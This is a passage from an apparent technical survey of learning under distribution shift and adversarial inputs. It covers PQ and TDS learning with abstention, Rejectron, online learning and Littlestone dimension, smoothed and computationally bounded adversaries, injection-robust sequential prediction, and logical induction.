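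In the four-group example, suppose F contains the true labelling function, so that λ is 0. If F contains only that function and h, the discrepancy is the rise in error from 3.2 to 13.4 percent, and the bound is exact. If F also contains a function that disagrees with h on all of groups C and D and nowhere else, the discrepancy is 60 − 20 = 40 points, and the bound rises to 43.2 percent. Enlarging F can lower λ, but it can also raise the discrepancy.

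The learner can estimate the first term from labelled training examples, and the discrepancy from unlabelled inputs drawn from both distributions. The number of unlabelled inputs needed grows with the VC dimension of F. The learner can't estimate λ from this data, because λ depends on the test labels. In the earlier example where every label flips, the discrepancy is 0 but λ is 100 percent, because every function is wrong about each input either before or after the change.

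The discrepancy takes little data to estimate but can take a very long time to compute. Computing it requires finding the function in F that disagrees with h as much as possible on test inputs while agreeing with it on training inputs. This is equivalent to labelling the training inputs with h's answers and the test inputs with the opposite answers, then finding the function in F that best fits these labels. For linear classifiers, finding the best fit to arbitrary labels is NP-hard. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, report that every known algorithm for computing such distances takes exponential time, even for linear classifiers and decision trees.

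Some methods try to lower the bound by reweighting the training data to resemble the test inputs. Stavropoulos objects that reweighting can also raise λ arbitrarily, and the learner can't observe the increase.

### Declining individual inputs

A large bound means that h may fail but doesn't help anyone avoid the failures. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets the learner abstain from predicting on some inputs. In one of its examples, a program trained on lung scans from before 2019 might miss abnormalities caused by COVID-19.

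The learner outputs a predictor h and a set S of inputs that it accepts. In PQ learning, some function f in F labels both the training and the test inputs. For every such f and every P and Q, the learner must achieve

P[x is not in S] + Q[x is in S and h(x) is wrong] ≤ ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. The first term is the share of training inputs that the learner would decline. The second is the share of test inputs that it accepts and gets wrong.

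The table applies this measure to the original classifier in the four-group example.

| Declined groups | Training inputs declined | Test inputs declined | Accepted errors in test | PQ total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 13.4% | 13.4% |
| D | 5% | 40% | 1.4% | 6.4% |
| C and D | 20% | 60% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Declining group D gives the lowest total. The accepted errors make up 1.4 percent of all test inputs. The classifier accepts 60 percent of inputs, so its error rate on those is about 2.3 percent.

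The declined share is limited under P, even though the predictor will be used under Q, because no definition can guarantee a low declined share under every Q. If Q produces only inputs unlike any in training, a careful learner has to decline nearly all of them. A limit under P still gives a limit under Q through the density-ratio bound, which applies to declined inputs as it does to errors. In the example, the bound is 8 × 5 = 40 percent, which equals the actual share declined under Q.

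A small example shows why the learner needs to see the test inputs. Suppose the true function is 1 inside some interval on a line and 0 outside it, and every training example has label 0. The interval could lie in any gap between training inputs. A learner that abstained in every gap would abstain almost everywhere. If it sees the test inputs, it can abstain only in gaps that contain more than k of them and answer 0 elsewhere. The interval fits inside a single gap, so the learner makes at most k mistakes on the test inputs.

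### Rejecting where consistent classifiers disagree

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this idea to any class of finite VC dimension with an algorithm called Rejectron:

1. Choose a function h in F that fits all n training examples.
2. Among the functions in F that agree with h on every training input, find the one that disagrees with h on the most accepted test inputs. Call it c.
3. If c and h disagree on at most a fraction ε of the test inputs, stop.
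4. Otherwise, decline every input on which c and h disagree, and return to step 2.

Step 2 uses the artificial labels described above for the discrepancy. Repeating each training input n + 1 times makes a single disagreement there outweigh all n test inputs together, so the best-fitting function agrees with h throughout the training data.

The true function f also fits the training data, so it is a candidate in step 2. If more than a fraction ε of the test inputs were both accepted and wrongly predicted by h, f would disagree with h on all of those inputs, and the algorithm would not have stopped. The algorithm therefore limits accepted errors to at most a fraction ε of the test inputs without identifying which candidate is f.

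Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. Because no round declines any of the n training examples, each one probably declines only about d/n of the training distribution, where d is the VC dimension and logarithmic factors are ignored. Over all rounds, the declined fraction is about d/(nε). Setting ε to about √(d/n) makes the two kinds of failure equally large.

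More precisely, let

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron declines at most ε* of the training distribution and accepts but misclassifies at most 2ε* of the test distribution Q. For upright rectangles, with d = 4 and δ = 5 percent, getting ε* down to 5 percent takes about 165,000 labelled examples and as many unlabelled test inputs, compared with about 5,100 labelled examples under the general bound without shift.

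Much of this increase is unavoidable. For every d, Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class of VC dimension d on which no learner can bring the expected PQ total below a constant times √(d/n), even with unlimited unlabelled inputs. Reducing the total to ε on such a class therefore takes on the order of d/ε² labelled examples, while PAC learning takes about d/ε.

A similar guarantee holds against an adversary who knows f, h, the training examples and the algorithm, and can then replace any of the test inputs. Such an adversary could find one input that h gets wrong and repeat it thousands of times. A selection rule fixed in advance can't adapt to this, but Rejectron chooses S after receiving the altered inputs, so it can detect the cluster of repeated inputs. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends the method to policies that act over many steps and can stop partway.

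Goldwasser and colleagues tested abstention on images of eight handwritten lower-case letters, using 56,000 images for training. Half of each test set was ordinary lower-case letters. The other half was capitals in one test set and, in another, near-copies of one misclassified image per letter, each with a single pixel slightly changed. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns from training data alone when to abstain, had an error rate of 0.81 percent on the images it accepted in the capitals test, but it failed on the near-copies. A much simpler method worked on both tests. It trains a second program to tell training images from test images, and abstains on those that look like test images. The experiment is a proof of concept, and the simpler method lacks the full algorithm's guarantee. In theory, a cluster of misclassified inputs can lie so close to ordinary inputs that no function in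 the class separates the two.

Label noise weakens the guarantee considerably. If some function in F errs on at most a fraction η of each distribution, no learner can guarantee that both the declined share and the accepted errors are below √(η/8). If η is 1 percent, this bound is about 3.5 percent.

Abstention can also do harm. In the four-group example, no one in group D gets a prediction. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that unequal rates of abstention can hurt groups that are rare in the training data, and say it is better to collect more representative data where possible.

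### Reliable agnostic learning

Rejectron needs an efficient way to find the best-fitting function, but PQ learning itself requires somewhat less. In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021), Kalai and Kanade proved that PQ learning is equivalent, up to polynomial factors, to reliable agnostic learning.

A positive reliable learner must almost never output 1 wrongly, and it must miss only slightly more positives than the best function in the class that never outputs 1 wrongly. A spam filter that must not delete genuine messages is an example. A negative reliable learner does the same for 0, and combining the two gives a predictor that outputs "don't know" when neither gives a reliable answer. The search in Rejectron has a similar asymmetry, since a candidate must agree with h on every training input but need not disagree with it on every test input.

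Reliable learning lies between PAC and agnostic learning in difficulty. It is hard even for very simple classes. An efficient reliable learner for conjunctions (ANDs of features) would give an efficient PAC learner for DNF formulas, and finding such a PAC learner is a long-standing open problem.

Assumptions about the training inputs can make the task easier. In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024), Goel, Shetty and colleagues give efficient PQ learning algorithms for several classes when the training inputs are Gaussian.

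### Accepting or rejecting the whole test distribution

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan proposed a coarser kind of abstention. A TDS learner (testable learning with distribution shift) receives the same data as a PQ learner, but it either rejects the test distribution as a whole or accepts it and outputs a predictor h for every input. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must satisfy two conditions:

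- Soundness: if the learner accepts, h has error at most ε under Q.
- Completeness: if P and Q are the same distribution, the learner accepts.

Completeness applies only when P and Q are the same, so a TDS learner may reject even when the difference between them is harmless. If every test input came from group A, for example, the original classifier would have an error of only 1 percent, but the learner could still reject. Even a learner that rejected after any change would satisfy the definition. But in high dimensions, detecting every possible change takes a number of samples exponential in the number of features, so an efficient learner has to look for the changes that could affect functions in its class.

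Klivans and colleagues do this by comparing moments, which are averages of products of features, such as the mean of x₁ or of x₁²x₂. Suppose the training inputs are Gaussian, with d independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, and the labels are +1 and −1. The basic algorithm has two steps:

1. Estimate all moments up to some degree k from the test inputs. Reject if any of them differs noticeably from its value in training.
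2. Otherwise, accept. Fit a polynomial p of degree at most k/2 to the training labels by least squares, and predict the sign of p(x).

The algorithm works when polynomials can closely "sandwich" the true function f. That is, two polynomials of degree at most k/2, p_down and p_up, satisfy p_down(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p_up(x) for every x, and the mean of (p_up − p_down)² under P is at most ε. The squared difference of two such polynomials has degree at most k, so its mean is nearly the same under Q as under P when the moments of P and Q match.

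Since f lies between the two polynomials, its squared distance from p_down is never more than (p_up − p_down)². Using the inequality (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b², we get

E_Q[(f − p)²] ≤ 2E_Q[(p_up − p_down)²] + 2E_Q[(p_down − p)²].

Both terms on the right contain only polynomials, so we can replace Q with P. The first term is then at most 2ε. Under P, the mean squared distance between p_down and f is at most ε, and the same bound holds for p because it fits f at least as well. The mean squared distance between p_down and p is therefore at most 4ε, so the second term is at most 8ε. Wherever the sign of p is wrong, (f − p)² is at least 1, so the test error is at most 10ε, apart from sampling error.

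This argument assumes nothing about Q beyond the moments that the learner has checked. Checking them is slow because there are about d^k of them. For linear classifiers, k has to grow roughly as 1/ε². With 100 features and ε at 10 percent, the running time is about 100^100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

When some function in the class fits all the labels, Klivans and colleagues reduce this running time to d^O(log 1/ε), or about 4.4 million in the same example if the logarithm has base 2. Their faster algorithm treats two cases separately. If both labels appear in the training data, the learner can locate the boundary between them very precisely. Only inputs close to the boundary are then uncertain, so the learner accepts if few test inputs fall there.

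If only one label appears in the training data, the boundary is far from the centre of that data and the learner can't locate it. But if a few moments of the test distribution match those of the training distribution, little of the test distribution can lie beyond the boundary. For example, a weighted sum of features with mean 0 and variance 1 can exceed 5 in absolute value at most 4 percent (1/25) of the time. If its fourth moment also has the Gaussian value of 3, the limit falls to about 0.5 percent (3/625). The learner can therefore predict that label everywhere.

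For some classes, certifying a predictor is much harder than finding one. A function is monotone if changing a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the answer from 1 to 0. Under the uniform distribution, known PAC learners for monotone functions take time exponential in roughly √d, where d is the number of features. Klivans and colleagues prove that any TDS learner takes time exponential in d. With 100 features, these are about 2^10 and 2^100 steps, ignoring constants.

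### Why the two kinds of abstention are equivalent

A PQ learner makes a separate decision about each input, so it seems to solve a harder problem than a TDS learner. One can turn a PQ learner into a TDS learner by rejecting the whole test distribution whenever the PQ learner declines many test inputs. The PQ learner declines few inputs if P and Q coincide, and whenever it declines few, counting each declined input as an error adds little to the test error.

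Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved the converse in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*. Any efficient TDS learner that works for every training distribution can be turned into an efficient PQ learner for the same class.

Suppose we run the TDS learner on P and Q. If it accepts, its predictor has low error on all test inputs, so a PQ learner can use that predictor without abstaining. If it often rejects, we learn that P and Q differ, but not which inputs are unusual.

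To find out, we can give the learner m training inputs in place of its m test inputs, then swap the test inputs back in one at a time. At the start the learner almost always accepts, by completeness, and at the end it often rejects. If m is 1,000 and the probability of acceptance falls by 50 percentage points, at least one swap must lower it by 0.05 points or more. If we fix the other 999 inputs at that step, we get a test for a single input that accepts training inputs slightly more often than test inputs. Klivans and colleagues call this a weak distinguisher, and its advantage is on the order of 1/m.

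Boosting is the standard way to combine many weak tests into a strong one. AdaBoost, the best-known version, repeatedly gives more weight to the inputs that earlier tests got wrong, then looks for a new weak test on the reweighted data. This can fail here because the TDS learner might accept the reweighted distributions. It would then output a predictor that is accurate under the reweighted test distribution but possibly very inaccurate under Q, and boosting could not continue without a new distinguisher.

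Klivans and colleagues avoid this by dividing the inputs into regions without changing any weights inside them. They run the TDS learner on P and Q restricted to each region. If it rejects, they use the resulting weak distinguisher to divide the region further. Eventually every region R is of one of three kinds:

- The TDS learner accepts on R. The PQ learner uses its predictor there.
- R contains almost only test inputs, so that P[R] ≤ ε · Q[R]. The PQ learner declines them.
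- R contains almost only training inputs, so that Q[R] ≤ ε · P[R]. The PQ learner accepts them and may predict anything.

The regions that the learner declines have a total probability under P of at most ε times their total probability under Q, so at most ε. By the same calculation, the regions where it may predict anything make up at most ε of the test distribution. Within the remaining regions, the error is at most ε. The overall error is the average of the regions' errors, weighted by their probabilities under Q, so errors on accepted inputs contribute at most 2ε in this outline. A reweighted distribution has no such simple relation to Q.

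In the four-group example, inputs from group D have the same distribution in training and test. A TDS learner restricted to that group would have to accept and output an accurate predictor, as long as some function in its class fits the labels. The resulting PQ learner could use the 5 percent of training examples that come from group D to answer for the group instead of declining it.

Dividing regions repeatedly could produce exponentially many. The construction prevents this by merging regions at each level, so that an input's position depends only on how many weak tests it has passed. Training inputs drift towards one end and test inputs towards the other. After T tests, the drift is about T/m and the random variation is about √T, so T must exceed m² before the two groups separate. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but it is far from practical: with m = 1,000 and ε = 1 percent, it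 needs about 4.6 million levels and over 10 trillion regions, ignoring a constant factor.

The proof also requires a TDS learner that works on every distribution it is given. The learner for Gaussian training data doesn't qualify, because a Gaussian distribution restricted to one region is no longer Gaussian.

### What the equivalence implies for linear classifiers

Without a shift, linear classifiers are among the easiest classes to learn when one of them fits the labels. TDS learning them is much harder if the training distribution is arbitrary. Combining the equivalence with Kalai and Kanade's result shows that reaching error ε is at least as hard as PAC learning the intersection of about 1/ε linear classifiers, and researchers don't know a polynomial-time algorithm even for the intersection of two. Requiring every input to be well away from the boundary doesn't remove the difficulty,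 because conjunctions meet that condition and TDS learning them is at least as hard as PAC learning DNF formulas. Efficient TDS learning therefore seems to need either an assumption about the training distribution, such as that it is Gaussian, or another source of information.

Klivans and colleagues show that membership queries are one such source. The learner may choose any inputs and ask for their labels before seeing the test inputs. Suppose the true label of x is the sign of w·x, where w and all the training and test inputs have length 1. The learner draws many random Gaussian points, asks for their labels, multiplies each point by its label (+1 or −1), and takes the average. The average, suitably scaled, is an estimate v of w, because the components in all other directions cancel.

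If v is within γ/3 of w, then v·x and w·x differ by at most γ/3 for every x of length 1. The learner accepts x when v·x is at least 2γ/3 in absolute value, which ensures that v·x and w·x have the same sign. This rule accepts every x for which w·x is at least γ in absolute value. For example, if γ is 0.3 and v is within 0.1 of w, the learner accepts every x for which v·x is at least 0.2 in absolute value.

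If most training inputs lie closer to the boundary than this, the learner changes coordinates with a Forster transform, which spreads the inputs out so that a noticeable share are far from the boundary. The learner accepts those inputs and repeats the process on the rest. With n features, about 4n ln(2/ε) rounds leave at most a fraction ε/2 of the training examples undecided. For n = 100 and ε = 5 percent, that is about 1,480 rounds.

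This learner is right on every input it accepts unless the estimates fail, which is unlikely. It therefore needs no information about Q and works for all test distributions at once. But someone has to label points that may look nothing like real data, and with 100 features and a 5 percent chance of failure, the constants in the proof require over a billion queries per round. The learner must be free to query any point, because earlier work had proved exponential lower bounds for this kind of learning when all queries must come from a ball of limited size.

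### Shift multiaccuracy

The definitions of PQ and TDS learning above assume that one function in the class produces all the labels. When no function fits perfectly, the usual agnostic version of TDS learning allows an accepted predictor a test error of

λ + opt + ε,

where opt is the lowest training error in the class. Suppose nothing changes between training and test. The best function then has error opt under both, so λ is 2·opt and the guarantee is 3·opt + ε. If opt is 20 percent, the learner may have an error of 60 percent, which is worse than guessing. An ordinary agnostic learner would reach 20 percent plus ε.

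Stavropoulos proposes a stricter condition. The shift multiaccuracy error of h is the largest value over all f in F of

Q[h(x) ≠ f(x)] − P[y ≠ f(x)],

where y is the training label. If this is at most ε, then h disagrees with each f on the test inputs at most ε more often than f is wrong in training. The learner can estimate both probabilities without test labels. When P and Q have the same inputs, the condition becomes a form of multiaccuracy. (For this comparison, the predictor outputs a random label that is 1 with the predicted probability.)

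Two inequalities connect the new measure to the classical bound:

shift multiaccuracy error ≤ multiaccuracy error in training + disc,

test error of h ≤ shift multiaccuracy error + λ.

The first follows from the definition of the discrepancy, since moving from P to Q raises the disagreement between h and any f by at most disc. The second uses the f with the lowest joint error. On a test input, h can be wrong only if f is wrong or h disagrees with f. The probability that f is wrong is its test error, and the probability of disagreement is at most f's training error plus the shift multiaccuracy error. The training and test errors of f add up to λ.

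The correction algorithm for multiaccuracy can reduce the training term to ε. The result is

test error of h ≤ λ + disc + ε.

Choosing h to minimize training error and applying the classical bound would add another opt term to the right-hand side. In the example without a shift, removing this term lowers the bound from 60 to 40 percent plus ε.

The new condition can favour a predictor that does worse when the test labels behave as they did in training. Suppose F contains only a function f and its opposite, and f is wrong on a random 20 percent of training labels. If h equals f, it disagrees with the opposite function on every input, but that function is wrong on only 80 percent of training labels, so h has a shift multiaccuracy error of 20 points. A predictor that randomly outputs f's label 80 percent of the time and the opposite label otherwise has a shift multiaccuracy error of 0. If the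 test labels all follow the opposite function, the random predictor is wrong 80 percent of the time and f is always wrong. But if the labels behave as they did in training, the random predictor is wrong 32 percent of the time and f is wrong 20 percent of the time.

So the sharper bound alone does not recover agnostic learning. Stavropoulos relies on another 2026 result, by Casacuberta and co-authors, which shows how to turn any efficient algorithm for multiaccurate prediction into an efficient agnostic learner if the class contains the opposite of each of its functions. This conversion increases the error above opt from ε to the order of √ε.

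By this reduction, known hardness results for agnostic learning also apply to the new version of TDS learning. For linear classifiers with Gaussian training inputs, algorithms that use only approximate averages of the data need time d^Ω(1/ε), and the best known algorithms take about d^(1/ε²). The exponent in the lower bound for the earlier definition was only about log(1/ε).

Stavropoulos also shows that the number of examples required is determined, up to polynomial factors, by the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how well its functions can match random labels on a sample. Agnostic learning under a known distribution can take far fewer examples because it doesn't have to detect a shift.

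None of these methods limits λ. If every label in group D flips while the four groups keep their training shares, the unlabelled inputs look the same as before. A TDS learner therefore has to accept, even though the original classifier's error on group D rises from 30 to 70 percent.

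## Inputs chosen one at a time by an adversary

PQ and TDS learners see the test inputs before they answer, but a spam filter has to classify each message as it arrives, and a sender whose message was blocked can rewrite the next one. Online learning covers such cases by dropping the input distribution and letting an adversary choose the inputs. In each round, the adversary picks an input, knowing all the learner's earlier predictions. The learner predicts the input's label and then sees the true one. In the simplest version, some function in a known class must fit all the labels. The learner's mistake bound is the largest number of mistakes that any adversary can force over any number of rounds.

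### Unlimited mistakes on a simple class

A threshold function on the interval from 0 to 1 gives label 1 to every number at or above some cut-off and label 0 to the rest. The class of all threshold functions has VC dimension 1 and is easy to learn under any fixed distribution. Suppose the learner answers 1 for inputs at or above the smallest positive example so far, and 0 otherwise. It errs in round t only if the new input is the smallest positive one among all t inputs. Independent inputs from a fixed distribution are equally likely to arrive in any order, so the probability of an error in round t is at most 1/t. The expected number of mistakes in T rounds is at most 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/T, which is about 14 for a million rounds.

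An adversary can make the same learner, or any other deterministic one, wrong every time. It starts with the input 1/2 and declares whichever label the learner did not predict. If that label is 1, the cut-off is at or below 1/2, and the next input is 1/4. If it is 0, the next input is 3/4. Each round halves the interval that contains the cut-off, and some cut-off always fits all the labels so far. After 20 rounds, the interval is about a millionth long, and the adversary can keep halving it forever. A learner that randomises is still wrong half the time on average if the adversary sets each label by a coin flip.

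### Littlestone dimension

The adversary's plan is a binary tree. Each node is an input with one branch for each label, and the label the adversary reveals determines the next input. A class shatters the tree if, for every path from top to bottom, some function in the class gives all the labels along it. The Littlestone dimension of the class is the depth of the deepest complete tree it shatters. An adversary with such a tree can force one mistake per level by always choosing the label the learner did not predict.

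Littlestone proved in 1988 that a learner can limit the mistakes an adversary forces to exactly this number, the Littlestone dimension of the set of functions. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) describes his method, the standard optimal algorithm. The learner keeps all the functions that fit the labels so far. Given an input x, it divides them into those that output 0 on x and those that output 1, and predicts the label whose group has the larger Littlestone dimension. If the whole set has dimension L, the two groups can't both have dimension L, because joining their shattered trees under x would give a shattered tree of depth L + 1. Each mistake therefore leaves the learner with a set of lower dimension, so it makes at most L mistakes. The 2022 paper also proves that the Littlestone dimension of the thresholds is infinite.

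The dimension is never below the VC dimension, since an adversary can ask about the points of a shattered set in turn. Some infinite classes still have a small dimension. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives the example of functions that output 1 on a single number and 0 everywhere else. A learner that answers 0 until it sees a positive example makes only one mistake. Restricting thresholds to a finite grid makes their dimension finite. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026) computes this dimension by noting that each input splits the remaining cut-offs into a lower and an upper part. With a million possible cut-offs, an adversary can force 19 mistakes.

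These theorems do not account for running time. The standard optimal algorithm has to compare the Littlestone dimensions of sets of functions that may be enormous, so it is not generally a bounded predictor.

### Small regret with bad predictors

If no function in the class fits the labels, the adversary can force mistakes indefinitely, so the learner is usually judged by its regret, which is the number of mistakes it makes minus the number made by the best single function in the class, chosen with hindsight. Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021) showed in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* that the lowest achievable regret is of order √(LT), where L is the Littlestone dimension and T is the number of rounds. This settled a question open since 2009.

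With L = 10 and T = 10,000, that is about 316 mistakes, or 3 percent of rounds, ignoring constants. As in agnostic learning, low regret implies accuracy only if the class contains an accurate function. Suppose the adversary repeats one input and alternates its labels between 0 and 1. Every function of the input is then wrong half the time. A learner that is also wrong half the time has no regret, although the rule "predict the opposite of the last label" would make at most one mistake. Adding functions to the class makes it more likely to contain an accurate one, but can also raise L.

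### An adversary that must spread its choices

The halving attack requires placing inputs with ever greater precision, which a smoothed adversary can't do. In each round it chooses a distribution, which may depend on all earlier rounds, and the input is drawn at random from it. The distribution is σ-smooth if it gives no set of inputs more than 1/σ times its probability under the uniform distribution. This is the density-ratio condition with B = 1/σ, except that the distribution can change every round. With σ = 0.001, each input must be spread over at least a thousandth of the interval, so after about ten halvings the adversary can no longer confine the input to the remaining gap.

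The idea comes from the analysis of algorithms such as the simplex method, which is fast in practice but exponentially slow on rare, contrived inputs. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, prove that for a class of VC dimension d, some learner has expected regret of at most about

√(T d ln(T/(dσ))) + d ln(T/(dσ)),

up to logarithmic factors, and that no learner can do much better in general. For thresholds with T equal to one million and σ = 0.001, the formula gives about 4,600 mistakes, or less than half a percent of rounds. Reducing σ to one in a million raises this only to about 5,300.

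Earlier bounds of this kind assumed that the adversary fixes its distributions in advance. One that adapts can make each input depend on the previous ones, which rules out the usual arguments about independent samples. Haghtalab and colleagues get around this with a coupling, which can be built as follows:

1. In each round, draw k points uniformly at random. Accept each point z with probability σ times its density under the adversary's distribution. This is at most 1 because the density is at most 1/σ.
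2. The first accepted point has exactly the adversary's distribution, so it can serve as the input.
3. Each point has probability σ of acceptance, so all k fail with probability at most e^(−σk). With σ = 0.001 and k = 20,700, this is about one in a billion.
4. Over a million rounds, all the adversary's inputs are therefore among kT independent uniform points, with probability about 99.9 percent.

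Independent uniform points rarely cluster in a small interval, and any subset of them has at most as many points in that interval as the full set. So if the learner replaces the set of all thresholds with a fine grid of about kT cut-offs, the cut-off nearest the best threshold disagrees with it on very few inputs. The learner then runs Hedge, the weighting rule from multi-distribution learning, on the grid. Hedge's regret depends on the logarithm of the number of cut-offs, so σ appears only inside a logarithm.

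Running Hedge on a grid is slow for richer classes, so researchers look for algorithms that only need a subroutine for finding the best function on a given dataset. According to *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022), such algorithms can be efficient against smoothed adversaries but not against unrestricted ones. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (2022) shows that, even against smoothed adversaries, they need a total running time of at least about 1/√σ to guarantee expected regret below T/200 on every class with at most 1/σ functions. For σ = 10^(−30), that is 10^15 steps, although ln(1/σ) is only 69. The proof uses a domain of 1/σ points, where every distribution is σ-smooth, so smoothness doesn't restrict the adversary.

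These algorithms also needed either samples from the reference distribution (the uniform one above) or labels that some function fits perfectly. *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych and Block, 2026) gives the first such algorithm whose average regret goes to zero without needing either.

### An adversary with limited computing power

Blanc and colleagues extend their work on samplable distributions to adversaries that are circuits with s gates. They again use functions that are 0 outside some set H of n-bit strings, but now H contains each string with probability 1/2. An unrestricted adversary can force at least 2^n/2 mistakes. Against a circuit with s gates, a learner that answers 0 unless it has already seen the input labeled 1 makes on the order of s log s mistakes. For n = 100 and s = 10,000, the two bounds are about 6 × 10^29 and 130,000,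 ignoring constants.

The proof is by counting circuits. This learner is deterministic, so the adversary's circuit alone determines the whole game, including the set of strings that the adversary ever labels 1. The adversary follows the rules only if all these strings are in H. If there are m of them, a random H contains them all with probability 2^(−m). There are few enough circuits of size s that, for some H, no circuit of that size can label many more than s log s strings 1 while following the rules. The learner errs only the first time it sees each of these strings, so it cannot make many more than s log s errors.

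As with samplable distributions, the guarantee can fail against a moderately larger adversary. For every s, Blanc and colleagues construct a class on which an adversary of size s log s times a polynomial in n forces 2^n/4 mistakes. The adversary goes through all the strings in order and contradicts the learner on every string in H. They also prove a separation for functions that small circuits can compute, assuming that one-way functions exist and that an online version of their conjecture about evasive sets holds.

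Limiting the adversary's computation and smoothing protect against different kinds of difficulty. Limiting computation barely helps with thresholds, because a tiny circuit can repeatedly halve an interval and force n mistakes on n-bit numbers. Smoothing defeats that attack, but it does not help with the functions on H, whose VC dimension is about 2^n/2.

### An adversary that inserts inputs into a random stream

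Many systems face both ordinary users and a few attackers, and can pass doubtful cases to a person. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) models this with a stream of independent draws from a "clean" distribution. Before each round, an adversary may choose to replace the draw with an input of its own. The learner predicts 0 or 1 or abstains, then sees the correct label but isn't told whether the input was clean. A fixed function in the class labels every input, including the injected ones. Mistakes count in every round, but abstentions count only on clean inputs.

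Suppose the clean distribution is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and the learner knows this. For thresholds, the learner tracks the gap between the largest input labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1. A new input inside the gap splits it in two. While the gap is longer than 1/T, the learner answers as if the cut-off were in the larger part. Each mistake at least halves the gap, so there are at most 20 mistakes in a million rounds. Once the gap is 1/T or shorter, the learner abstains on any input inside it. A clean input falls in the gap with probability at most 1/T, so the learner abstains on at most one clean input in expectation. The adversary can continue its halving attack, but the learner abstains every time and is not penalized for it.

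For general classes, Goel and colleagues replace the length of the gap with the probability that the functions still in play shatter k random clean inputs, and work down from k = d to k = 1. This takes on the order of d² log T mistakes. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, add up these probabilities for all k, with weight β^k. The learner abstains if the total would stay large whichever label turned out to be right, and otherwise predicts the label that leaves the larger total. For any β > 0, it makes at most

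d ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3)

mistakes and at most 2T/β expected clean abstentions. With β = T, the number of mistakes grows as d log T, as Goel and colleagues had conjectured was possible.

When the clean distribution is unknown, past inputs are a poor guide to it because the adversary may have injected most of them. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first algorithm for every class of finite VC dimension. When balanced, its mistakes and clean abstentions are both of order T^(3/4). Blanchard and colleagues improve this to T^α mistakes and dT^(1−α) clean abstentions, where the user chooses α between 0 and 1, and prove that no learner can do better on every class by more than a constant factor. Their learner counts shattered sets among the inputs seen so far, without estimating the clean distribution. The proof uses only the random order of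 the clean inputs, which makes each of them equally likely to be the newest.

For d = 1 and a million rounds, the bounds are as follows. The last three rows leave out constants.

| Clean distribution | Mistakes | Expected clean abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Known (β = T) | 48 | 2 |
| Unknown, α = 1/3 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Unknown, α = 1/2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Unknown, α = 2/3 | 10,000 | 100 |

The adversary may adapt to the learner when the distribution is known, but the results for unknown distributions require it to fix its injections in advance. Blanchard and colleagues have a version that allows adaptive injections for linear classifiers, among other classes, but with p features over T rounds, it adds about p⁵ (log T)⁵ mistakes to the bound. With 10 features and a million rounds, that is about 50 billion, so the bound is useful only in much longer games. Yu and Blanchard list the adaptive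 case for all classes of finite VC dimension as an open question.

### Which opponent fits which situation

Assuming a smoothed adversary is reasonable for inputs that pass through a noisy process, such as sensor readings, but not for spam, because a spammer controls every character of a message. We can safely assume that any real adversary has limited computing power, but the guarantee depends on how limited that power is, and the halving attack needs very little of it.

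Yu and Blanchard mention content moderation and medical diagnosis as uses. The injection model fits both, provided that abstaining leads to something safe and someone eventually finds the right label, though versions of the algorithms also work if the label stays hidden after an abstention. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that guesses which way a program will branch and starts work early. A processor that waits loses only the time a correct guess would have saved, and the right answer always appears. If the ordinary inputs change over time, the new ones count as injections. The limit on mistakes still holds, but the learner may abstain on all the new inputs.

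### Traders as opponents

Mathematical questions have no natural input distribution either. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) judges a predictor of mathematical facts by whether anyone can make money from its probabilities. Each day, the predictor sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each sentence, and a share is worth $1 if the sentence is true. A separate process slowly publishes theorems. Traders see the prices and buy or sell using strategies computable in polynomial time.

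A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount but its possible gains grow without limit. These gains and losses are the values of its holdings under every assignment of truth values consistent with the theorems published so far. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader can buy one share a day. It risks a limited sum before the proof appears and gains 50 cents a day afterwards. A logical inductor is a predictor that no efficient trader can exploit.

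Garrabrant and colleagues construct a logical inductor by listing all efficient traders, giving each a budget, and combining them into a single trader, with less weight on traders later in the list. Each day, the algorithm searches for prices at which the combined trader can make almost no profit. Such prices exist because a trader's orders must change continuously with the price. Without that rule, a sentence such as "my price is below 50 cents" would have no stable price, since traders would buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at 50 cents or above.

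Several guarantees follow because a trader could profit from any violation:

- The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.
- In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability, with price 1 for every theorem.
- If an efficient program generates one theorem per day, the price of the n-th theorem on day n approaches 1, even if its proof will take far longer than n days to appear.
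- If the digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the n-th digit is a 7" on day n approaches 10 cents.

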